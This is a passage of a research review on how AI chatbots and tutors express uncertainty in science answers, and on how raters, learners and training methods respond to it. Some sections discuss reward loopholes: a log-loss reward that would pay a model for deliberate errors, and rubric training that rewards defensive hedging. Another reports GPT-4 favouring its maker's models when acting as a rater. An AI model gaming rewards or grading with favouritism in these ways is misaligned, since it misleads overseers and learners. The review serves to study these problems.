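This is encouraging for using experts to rate answers to open questions. Physicians may disagree about the right treatment and still agree on whether a response conveyed that the evidence is divided. Among seven groups of criteria, physicians also disagreed least often on the hedging group, at 19.2%.

The result is limited because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and 94% of cases had just two raters. A yes-or-no decision on a written criterion is also easier than judging whether an account of a scientific debate is fair. Still, the result suggests that giving raters complete questions would be an easy way to improve such studies. Raters who see only "Does saffron help?" have to guess whether the reader is a curious pupil or someone thinking of stopping their antidepressants.

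### A scale for expressed uncertainty

Bulian and colleagues' raters had a one-sentence description of good uncertainty handling. A rubric, or written list of scoring criteria, can describe each level of quality. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) includes a five-point scale for how well an answer handles uncertainty. The table illustrates each level with an invented answer to the question of whether saffron tea relieves depression.

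| Score | What the scale describes | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False certainty about something ambiguous | Saffron tea relieves depression. |
| 2 | A generic hedge | Saffron tea may help, but please consult a doctor. |
| 3 | Names the source of the uncertainty | Saffron tea may help, but hardly anyone has tested the tea itself. |
| 4 | Confidence in proportion to the evidence, with known and unknown kept apart | Small, short trials suggest that saffron capsules ease depression. Whether the tea does is unknown, because hardly anyone has tested it. |
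| 5 | Also sorts claims into established, probable, possible and unresolved, and gives a next step or says why none exists yet | Antidepressants and talking therapy help many people. Saffron capsules may help too, but the trials were small and lasted only weeks. Nobody knows whether the tea works, and it would take a trial of the tea to find out. |

This scale separates the answers at levels 2 and 3, which a phrase table does not, because it measures whether an answer includes the reason for a hedge. The answer that scores 5 also shows that three claims each have a different level of support.

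An answer that cited invented trials could score 5 on this scale and lose marks only under the rubric's separate heading for accuracy. The scale also assumes that there is some uncertainty to express. "Carbon dioxide traps heat" has the right level of confidence, which fits level 4, but it has nothing to sort into probable and possible. If developers reward a model for scoring 5, it may learn to add doubts to settled facts. Jiang and colleagues let raters mark parts of the rubric as not applicable, and a version for science teaching would need to say when to do so. They also point out that one well-judged answer doesn't show calibration, because measuring it requires many answers and known outcomes. Nobody has yet tested whether raters using the scale agree.

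Raters would probably agree more if the criteria were specific to the question. The guidelines in *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of expert-level science problems, call for each criterion to have an explicit condition for passing or failing. For saffron, one criterion might be "says that the trials tested capsules and not tea". Someone who knows the evidence has to write such criteria for every question. Huebscher and colleagues had Gemini draft theirs from earlier answers and human ratings, and senior climate scientists revised the drafts. The scientists found the drafts impressive but sometimes lacking in nuance, and prone to the overconfidence of a literature that over-represents positive findings.

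### When a model is the rater

Expert time is scarce. Blasingame and colleagues' information scientists have typically needed about eight hours to write one evidence summary, and developers release new models every few weeks. Many researchers therefore use a model to rate explanations.

Bulian and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the explanations, giving it the same criteria and critiques as the human raters. The table shows the average scores for uncertainty.

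| Model that wrote the answers | Human raters | GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 2.55 | 2.00 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-002) | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| PaLM 2 | 2.25 | 1.92 |
| InstructGPT (turbo) | 2.24 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4 | 2.21 | 2.05 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-003) | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| ChatGPT | 2.05 | 2.00 |

GPT-4 and the humans both gave all seven models poor ratings, but they ranked the models differently. GPT-4 ranked its own answers first and the humans' second-place model last. Across the eight criteria, the team found that GPT-4 rated models from OpenAI, its maker, more generously than people did.

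A newer model rater did better in the later climate study, though it's hard to say how much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked GPT-5 first of seven systems and itself fourth, so it didn't obviously favour its own answers. The human experts, mostly PhD students and postdocs, ranked GPT-5 last of the five systems they judged. Senior climate scientists then judged 72 of the comparisons on which Gemini and these experts had disagreed. Huebscher and colleagues report that the senior scientists sided with Gemini, and suspect that the other experts had grown used to Gemini's style while preparing the data.

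The scores support this less clearly than the report suggests. On the usual Elo scale, the experts' scores imply that Claude Opus 4.1 would beat GPT-5 in about 77% of comparisons, while the model rater's scores imply 48%. The senior scientists' scores imply 65%, roughly midway between the two, with a margin of error that includes both.

Model raters seem to be better at checking whether something is present than at judging whether it's good. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested AI agents on open research problems, using criteria that scientists wrote before seeing the AI's papers. A model applying these criteria matched the experts on all 41 decisions about whether a paper had done what was asked, but agreed with them on only about 80% of the major weaknesses that the criteria covered. In one case, an expert objected that a paper's comparisons with other methods didn't explain why its own method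 was designed as it was, while the model had counted the comparisons as substantive because they were there. A model rater might likewise give full marks to an explanation that names three theories of superconductivity without saying how they differ.

Errors of this kind tend to make the models look better than they are. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares automated assessments of research ideas with ratings from 5,259 scientists and warns that people will become too optimistic about AI if AI does the judging.

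Anyone using a model as a rater should first compare it with human raters on a sample of the same kind of answer. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, but easy cases make up most of that average. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest checking how such graders do when physicians disagree. Jiang and colleagues think models could plausibly score accuracy, reasoning and diagnosis after a check against human ratings, but they don't include uncertainty in that list.

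Other precautions are easy to take. Huebscher and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, because models can favour whichever comes first, and had software check that the cited links existed. Using a rater from a different company than the model under test would reduce the risk of favouritism.

Planting faults in some answers and leaving others sound would test more directly how well raters judge uncertainty. A researcher could replace the specific reason for doubt in a good answer about saffron with "more research is needed", then add the same phrase to a good answer about carbon dioxide. A usable rater should mark down both altered answers but not the originals.

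## Experiments with readers and learners

An explanation that satisfies an expert can still mislead a student who overlooks its hedges or takes them to mean that scientists know nothing. Researchers can test for this by giving people answers that express different degrees of uncertainty and recording what they believe or do next.

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring one that is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested people who used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate answers when it was wrong. Anything that lowers trust in every answer therefore tends to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. A study that measures only overreliance can't show whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

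### How readers understand a chatbot's confidence

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI users in the United States what a label such as "85% confident" on a chatbot's answer would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, which would make further checking unnecessary. Several people switched between meanings within a single interview.

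The same team then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about how to care for a snake plant, what dose of a blood-pressure drug to take, or how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons. Some answers were wrong, such as 8 metres per second squared for the block, when the right answer is 2. Most screenshots also had an indicator of confidence or sources, such as a "high confidence" label or a figure of 30%.

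The confidence indicators had little effect. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Even the low-confidence answers scored above the midpoint of 3.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust the most and that cautious indicators may be preferable. The larger fall could be partly because people had rated the high-confidence answers more highly to begin with. The participants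 also didn't need the answers they were rating, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with them.

Wording has had a stronger effect in other work. UC Irvine (2025) describes an experiment in which readers saw explanations that included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and their confidence in the answer closely followed the phrase. They were also more confident in longer explanations than in shorter ones. This could be a problem for hedges that give a reason. Explaining that the saffron trials were small and tested capsules is meant to lower a reader's confidence, but the added length might raise it.

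Longer answers may have benefits too. Shao, Carradini and colleagues analysed two years of public conversations with a chatbot about water issues and found that depth of learning was more closely related to how much the chatbot wrote than to how certain it sounded. But people who were already curious may have drawn longer answers from it, so this is weak evidence that longer answers cause deeper learning.

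Expressed uncertainty also affects which findings people pass on. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score the certainty of more than 2 million Twitter posts about research. They compared posts by the same user, so that accounts with many followers wouldn't distort the result, and found that people shared the more uncertain posts less often. An experiment gave the same result using posts that a language model had written in more and less certain versions.

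Sharing a post is different from believing it, but this pattern still gives an advantage to claims that overstate the evidence. One of the study's examples of a highly certain post presents research from a single Indian state as proof that nobody needs a second vaccine booster. A student who gets science news from social media will probably see more posts like that than careful ones.

### When the tutor is wrong

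In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well learners catch a tutor's mistakes. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. Participants could report a problem with any response by clicking a button below it, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

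According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the lower scores show that many didn't work around them.

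The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though such differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The figures also measure only what happens after a model makes an error, not how often a current model would make one. Leading models now make few mistakes in introductory statistics.

The learners' reasons for not checking will probably hold true for longer than the numbers. Many checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner knows too little to notice conflicts. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did because it sounded fluent and sure. People who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often.

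Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors, while women and people who knew less statistics had larger drops in their scores. Tiffany Li, who led the work, suggests that teachers might withhold a chatbot until students have learned the basics. Students would then have some knowledge to check its answers against, but they would go without its help when they need it most.

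*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of eight students, found that they trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was always available and they didn't have to fear being judged. Distrust alone therefore doesn't seem to keep students from relying on AI, and a survey question about trust may be a poor guide to what they do with an answer.

### A warning on every answer

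The simplest remedy is to add a warning to every answer. Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*. In spring 2024, 199 students in a university database course completed an assignment with access to a tutor built on GPT-4. Students answered the first question alone, then consulted the tutor and could revise their answer. For about half the students, the tutor ended each response with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

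The tutor was bad at this question. It tended to agree with whatever students suggested, and many students asked whether a particular option was correct. On average, students lost 0.10 of a mark out of 1 by revising their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. They had begun the assignment with fairly low trust in chatbots, averaging 3.15 out of 7.

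| | With disclaimers | Without disclaimers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, out of 1 | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Number of changes to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26 | 22 | 0.03 |

Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce overreliance. Their evidence is suggestive but weak, since a difference in scores this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if disclaimers had no effect. The design also favoured disclaimers because the tutor's advice was poor, so anything that made students ignore it would help their scores. The same disclaimers might have lowered scores on a question that the tutor understood.

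No student mentioned the disclaimers in their written comments. Many asked for something more specific, such as a percentage for each answer, citations, or a link to the relevant course material. Some wanted the instructor to guarantee the tool, and one wanted any mistakes in an assignment to count against the tutor, not the student. A general disclaimer instead leaves all the checking to students without telling them what to check.

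In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed up the planted-error study with a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The team suggests that warnings need to be more credible, and that learners need other ways to stay engaged if they stop using the chatbot.

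A warning on every answer could reduce errors without improving learning. Suppose a hypothetical tutor is right 90 times in 100, and a student accepts 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. If the warning lowers this to 70%, the student will accept 2 fewer wrong answers (7 instead of 9) but also 18 fewer right ones (63 instead of 81). If the student looks up each rejected answer, the loss may be small or even become a gain, but many students won't do this.

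The same study also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at spotting logical errors in its answers, but they didn't consult other resources more. The shorter answers may have made the reasoning easier to follow. Together with the Irvine result on length, this is a reason to keep explanations of uncertainty brief.

In *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 school students using maths software that sets problems and offers hints. Students who saw a warning that the system might make mistakes asked for significantly more hints than those who didn't, although the software behaved identically for both groups.

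It seems odd to ask a system for more help after hearing that it may be wrong, but perhaps students wanted hints to check whether a rejected answer was really a mistake. Asking for more hints can be a sign of careful work or a way to avoid thinking, and a count of hints doesn't distinguish the two. Bo and colleagues' finding that students with disclaimers wrote longer messages can be interpreted in similar ways. A warning clearly changes how students use a tool, but none of these three studies shows that it helps them learn more.

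### Hedging only the doubtful answers

A tutor could instead hedge selectively, expressing doubt only where it is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared perfect selective hedging with hedging based on the AI's own uncertainty. Participants judged an AI's turns in a joint task. In one version, the researchers hedged exactly the turns that were wrong. In the other, hedges were placed according to how widely the AI spread its probabilities over the possible answers. This second method hedged 42 turns, of which 29 were wrong and 13 were right.

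| Who placed the hedges | Turns | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| Researchers | Right, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| The AI | Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| The AI | Right, hedged by mistake | 87% | 49% |
| The AI | Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |

With perfect hedges, people accepted far fewer wrong turns, and the small drop for right turns wasn't statistically significant. The AI's own hedges helped much less. On these figures, a person judging all 42 hedged turns would have accepted about five fewer wrong ones, but also about five fewer right ones. People also accepted slightly more of the errors the AI hadn't hedged, possibly because they took the missing hedge as reassurance. These numbers come from a few dozen turns, and the fall from 57% to 41% could be due to chance.

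In this study, 69% of the AI's hedges were on wrong answers, which could be hard for a good science tutor to match. A tutor that answers 95% of questions correctly might hedge 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. In 1,000 answers, it would hedge 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so about 70% of its hedges would be false alarms. As models make fewer errors, a larger share of their hedges will fall on right answers unless they also get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Students who notice this may learn to ignore the hedges.

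A study with a robot tutor shows that a misplaced hedge can do harm. In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 Swedish high-school students discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot that has a humanlike face. The student answered first, and the robot then argued for its own answer, which was right on six statements and wrong on two easy ones.

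In one experiment with students, a robot sounded certain ("I'm convinced that it's true"), neutral or uncertain ("I'm a little unsure but I think it is true"), with speech and facial expressions to match. Students sided with the robot 94.4% of the time when it seemed certain, 82.6% when neutral and 71.4% when uncertain. González-Oliveras and colleagues conclude that educational robots should match the certainty they display to the reliability of their information.

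That advice is sensible, but their experiment tested only half of it. The robot's certainty varied on four statements, all of them correct, so the results measure the harm that hedging can do. Students rejected a correct answer 29% of the time when the robot seemed unsure and 6% when it seemed certain. The study can't show whether doubt would have protected students from wrong answers, because the robot always sounded neutral when it was wrong.

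The robot study also conflicts with the planted-error study on whether experienced users are more at risk. Students with more experience of language models were more likely to follow the robot, especially on the two easy statements it got wrong, whereas statistics learners with more chatbot experience caught more of the planted errors. Experience might teach some people where chatbots fail and make others comfortable accepting their answers. The robot study had only 40 students, so the difference could also be due to chance in who took part.

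### Teaching learners to judge their own certainty

The experiments discussed so far test whether people trust the right answers while using the AI. Teachers also care about students' calibration, meaning how well students judge their own knowledge afterwards.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people become better calibrated by watching an AI's probabilities. The 300 participants, recruited online, judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. None needed any medical training. The experiment took about an hour and had these steps:

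1. Participants studied 40 labelled examples, half of them blasts.
2. They gave the probability that each of 100 new cells was a blast and learned the right answer after each one.
3. They judged another 100 cells, and after each one saw the AI's prediction instead of the right answer. They knew that the AI was about 94% accurate.
4. They judged a final set of cells with no AI and no feedback. A more accurate set of probabilities, measured by the Brier score, gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

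The AI was an image classifier. The researchers showed every group predictions from the same model and varied only how they displayed them, with 100 participants in each group. One group saw the model's original probabilities. These were too cautious for a model that is right 94% of the time, because it was trained on people's probability judgements and reproduced their level of doubt. Another group saw probabilities corrected to match the model's accuracy, which were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, for more than 80% of the cells. The last group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

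The table shows calibration error, the part of the Brier score that measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the cells were blasts. A calibration error of zero means there was no gap.

| Display | The AI's own error | Participants' error before | Participants' error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Corrected to match accuracy | 0.005 | 0.062 | Essentially unchanged |
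| Category only | – | 0.067 | Essentially unchanged |

Only the group that saw the badly calibrated display became better calibrated. This seems to be because participants started out far too confident. They classified about 70% of the cells correctly in the first test, yet nearly half of their probabilities were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time also gives extreme probabilities, so watching it gave them no reason to change. The badly calibrated display was more cautious, and its level of doubt was closer to what their own performance justified.

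To measure how far people overstated their certainty, the researchers fitted this equation:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a participant gave and $q$ is how often cells given that probability were blasts. Perfect calibration means $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and an $\alpha$ below 1 means that the stated probabilities were too extreme. In the group with the cautious display, $\alpha$ rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so participants were still overconfident, but considerably less than before. Ignoring the small $\beta$ term, when they gave a probability of 90%, the cell was a blast about 65% of the time before they saw the AI and about 77% of the time afterwards.

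The participants had not learned which cells were hard to judge. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The researchers also rescaled everyone's answers to remove any general over- or underconfidence. If participants had learned to tell easy cells from hard ones, the rescaled answers should have become more informative in the two groups that saw probabilities. The rescaled answers improved only slightly, and about equally in all three groups. Participants seem to have become less confident in all their judgements. If so, a cell they would once have rated at 90% would now get about 76%.

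This is a real improvement for a novice, but a simple written tip to give less extreme probabilities might have produced it too, and no group in the experiment received one. All testing took place in one session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts or carries over to other tasks.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about written explanations. Participants saw the AI's certainty as a number after each of 100 similar pictures of cells, so they could repeatedly compare it with their own. A student who asks why carbon dioxide traps heat reads several paragraphs once and may never estimate a probability. A good explanation also gives the reasons for any doubt, which the numbers in the experiment did not.

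General caution helped with blood cells because participants were overconfident about nearly all of them, but a science student needs to be cautious about saffron and confident about carbon dioxide. If a tutor understated its confidence on every topic, students might copy its tone and become less sure of settled facts. The study warns against secretly misreporting a model's confidence and suggests keeping the accurate figure available and openly labelling any altered one as a teaching aid.

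### Tentative language and trust in science

Teachers sometimes worry that students who hear "studies suggest" will conclude that scientists are guessing. Rude, in *What Do Students Hear When Science Says "We're Not Sure"?*, argues that this interpretation is reasonable because "scientists believe" sounds like an opinion in everyday English. The problem may be worse for students learning English and science together. Rude advises teachers to stop at such phrases, ask students what they think they mean, and tie the uncertainty to a particular finding. This advice is untested commentary, but a chatbot could easily follow it by saying what a follow-up study might change.

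Survey evidence suggests that students can see science as open to change and still trust it. In *Perceptions of Science amongst College Students*, Nyutu, Cobern and colleagues asked 167 students in an introductory biology course how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that scientific knowledge is accurate (average 3.69), can be trusted (3.82) and can change in light of new evidence (4.51). Trust correlated strongly with seeing science as accurate (0.63) and weakly but positively with seeing it as open to change (0.18).

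Nyutu and colleagues nevertheless warn that too much emphasis on uncertainty may erode trust. Their data don't show this, but can't rule it out either, because nearly all the students agreed that science can change and there were few who disagreed to compare them with. The strong correlation between the "accurate" and "can be trusted" answers is also less informative than it looks, because the two questions are nearly the same. Most of the students were science majors, and their views on change accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust. In earlier research that the study builds on, many trainee teachers said they hesitated to trust scientific knowledge because it is tentative.

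Experiments on how admitting uncertainty affects trust have had mixed results. In a review of these experiments, Stavrova and colleagues report that it lowered trust in a finding only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. Admitting uncertainty can also make scientists seem less competent but more honest. When figures are available, a range such as "between 20% and 40%" may therefore lower trust less than "possibly around 30%", and it gives the student more information.

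Students' beliefs about knowledge might also affect what they want from a chatbot. For example, those who see science as fixed facts may have little patience for an answer that describes a debate. Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar (2026), in *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning*, compared beliefs and chatbot preferences among 1,048 students taking a physics course for future engineers. Before using a chatbot, the students chose the style they would prefer. They also took a standard survey of beliefs about physics, including "evolving knowledge" questions that measure whether they can avoid seeing science as either fixed or mere opinion.

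| Preferred chatbot | Share of students | Total belief score | "Evolving knowledge" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives hints first, then answers if the student is stuck | 52% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| Gives direct answers | 39.6% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| Only guides with hints and questions | 7.6% | 68.8% | 65.9% |

The differences are tiny and were no longer statistically significant after a correction for six tests. If more sophisticated beliefs made students want to work things out for themselves, the students who wanted only hints should have scored highest on evolving knowledge, but they scored lowest. That part of the survey has only three questions, and students' answers to them were barely consistent with each other. The study gives no good reason to match a chatbot's style to a student's beliefs. None of the three options concerned uncertainty, so the study also doesn't show whether students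 prefer answers that mention a scientific dispute.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the science

Nearly all the experiments with learners vary what students are told about whether the AI may be wrong, as with the disclaimers, the unsure robot and the warning in the maths software. Few studies vary what participants are told about the state of the research. Stavrova and colleagues did, but they measured sharing rather than learning. The survey on generic statements in science communication also did, but its participants weren't trying to learn the subject.

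Acceptance rates, the main measure in the studies of wrong answers, are suitable only for measuring doubt about the AI. If a tutor writes "physicists disagree about what makes the electrons pair up", a student who becomes less willing to accept the sentence because it mentions disagreement has misunderstood it, but this would look like healthy caution in an acceptance rate.

One condition in the experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that readers may not distinguish an AI's low confidence from disagreement among experts. Some participants saw no confidence label, but instead read an answer that expressed doubt in its text and included some source icons. The low-confidence answer to the physics question included a warning that "there may be disagreement in the math world" about how to calculate the acceleration. No such disagreement exists, since the calculation uses Newton's second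 law. The experiment found no sign that claims like this affected accuracy ratings differently from an ordinary low-confidence label. The effects were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference, but it's worrying that an invented dispute about basic physics didn't stand out.

A fairly cheap experiment could directly test how students interpret statements of uncertainty and disagreement. Students could read about a settled topic, such as carbon dioxide, and an open one, such as high-temperature superconductivity. Each explanation would come in a plain version, one that adds "I may be wrong about this", and one that adds "researchers disagree about this". The students would then say whether scientists agree on the answer, how sure they are that the explanation is accurate, and whether they would check it. For superconductivity, a good statement of disagreement should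 help more students recognise that the question is open without making them doubt the description of the rival theories. For carbon dioxide, the statement that researchers disagree would be false, and the test would show how many students believe it.

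## Attempts to build it into models and teaching tools

A developer who wants an AI tutor to express doubt in the right places can change its instructions, retrain the model behind it, or control which sources it uses. Most developers will probably start by changing the instructions, because this is the cheapest option and works even when only the model's maker can retrain it.

### Better instructions

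Telling models to hedge when unsure helps some a great deal and others hardly at all. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for an instruction that would work more widely. Without any instruction, 16 models had average scores for faithful wording of 0.36 to 0.54 across ten datasets, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. With whichever simple prompt suited each dataset best, the range was 0.50 to 0.62.

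The MetaFaith method uses one model to write a chatbot's standing instructions. The team asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to describe an assistant with a keen sense of how sure it is and to add examples of hedges, then gave this text to the chatbot. Averaged over the datasets, scores for faithful wording rose by up to 0.24 compared with a plain request to express uncertainty, and accuracy stayed about the same. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answer 83% of the time.

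The team calls the description of self-awareness crucial, but their comparison suggests that the examples of hedges often help more. The table shows scores on PopQA, with instructions that GPT-4o wrote.

| Model | Plain request | Examples of hedges only | Self-awareness and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
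| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The examples alone produced about half the gain in Gemini and more than four-fifths of it in Llama. A teacher could probably get much of the benefit by adding a short list of good hedges to the prompt.

Techniques for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy don't necessarily improve how it words uncertainty. When researchers had GPT-4o mini go through relevant facts and reflect on them before answering SciQ's science questions, its score for wording fell from 0.51 to 0.21.

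These models are all old, but newer ones have the same problem. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models still typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

A tutor with a perfect score could still be unreliable about saffron tea, because the score doesn't take the evidence into account. A prompt can ask a model about the evidence directly, but doing so raised GPT-4's scores for uncertainty only slightly in a test on climate questions.

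### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing in the same way as most tests do. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a reward that also scores the model's stated confidence $q$:

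$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second term is the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

This rule rewards a model both for finding the answer most likely to be right and for stating its chances accurately. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports probability $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The best report is $q = p$, which gives $p^2$, so a model that gives bad answers and admits they are bad still gets a lower expected reward than one that gives better answers and reports their chances accurately.

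Not every proper scoring rule has this property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that log-loss, which has no upper limit on its penalty, would let a model score higher by making deliberate errors. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right and log-loss replaces the Brier score, giving that answer with 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer the model knows to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0. Deliberate errors score higher on average whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

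It's unclear how much this matters in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that the MIT team tried rewards with loopholes of this kind but didn't show concrete evidence of models exploiting them on practical datasets.

The Brier reward substantially improved calibration, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others, without reducing accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, which could be useful for a tutor that shows its working.

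Like calibration tests, these rewards need known answers, so they can't train a model to describe the dispute over superconductivity. Ibis0's training used experimental results as the answers and improved its discrimination, but the improvement hardly transferred to new fields.

### Training with a simulated listener

An accurate percentage is little use to a student who goes by how an answer sounds. An earlier project, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on the impression their answers make:

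1. A small model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions.
2. Software deleted the answer itself from each text, leaving only the phrasing around it.
3. Another model, acting as a listener, accepted or rejected the answer based on how confident the rest sounded.
4. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected. A wrong answer that the listener accepted counted as the worst outcome.

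In a test on 100 trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and didn't reject significantly more right ones. This is a better result than most of the experiments with learners achieved, because general warnings tend to lower trust in right and wrong answers alike. The trained model also declined to answer more often when it was likely to be wrong.

The difficulty for science teaching is that the model learned to adopt an authoritative tone and add details when it was right, because those persuaded the listener. The method also ranks a right answer that the listener rejects below one that it accepts. If "saffron helps" and "saffron may help" were both marked correct, training would favour the first whenever the hedge made the listener reject the second.

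### Training on a rubric

A rubric can give credit for parts of an explanation that a right-or-wrong mark leaves out. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for medical conversations. For each conversation, their system, ORBIT, retrieves similar cases and their scoring criteria from HealthBench. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, uses these as examples to draft criteria for the new case. The model in training then writes eight responses, and a larger model checks each one against every criterion. Each response's reward is the total points for the criteria it meets.

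In one test case, a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea as a treatment for mild depression. Wang and colleagues give four of the 15 criteria, shortened here.

| Criterion | Points | Met before training? | Met after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the tea works as well as other antidepressants | −10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that the tea may support mood but isn't enough as the only treatment | +8 | No | Yes |
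| Discusses the clinical trials and keeps their uncertainty | +7 | No | Yes |
| Recommends asking a health professional first | +6 | No | Yes |

On these four criteria, the original model's response scores −10 and the trained model's scores 21. The trained model rejected the request for a "definitive" statement and separated the limited evidence from claims about treatment.

The points also show how a model trained on criteria like these could learn to sound careful without learning why care is needed. Advice to see a professional earns nearly as many points as a discussion of the trials, although the same advice would fit almost any health question. None of the four criteria requires the model to say that the trials mostly tested capsules.

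Across the hardest HealthBench conversations, the gains were large.

| Model | Total score | Hedging conversations | Communication quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 7.0 | 12.2 | 57.5 |
| After 2,000 training conversations | 27.5 | 32.2 | 45.3 |
| After 28,000 | 37.3 | 43.8 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in communication quality to longer responses and "defensive hedging", which the criteria encourage by penalising omissions and false reassurance. They argue that missing a warning sign is worse than being wordy. This argument is convincing for a patient with chest pain, but less so when a pupil asks why carbon dioxide traps heat and the answer includes three disclaimers. Rubrics for science teaching would need to deduct points for unnecessary hedges.

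The rubrics may not account for all of the improvement either. The team also trained a version of the model only to imitate a larger medical model's responses. On 200 test cases, ORBIT scored 4.7 points higher than that version, but the uncertainty range of −1.2 to 10.5 points includes zero.

### Explaining doubt from conflicting sources

A model can also explain its doubt by pointing to sources that conflict. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system called CLUE that works as follows:

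1. A model reads a claim and two passages of evidence, and CLUE records the probabilities it gives to "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
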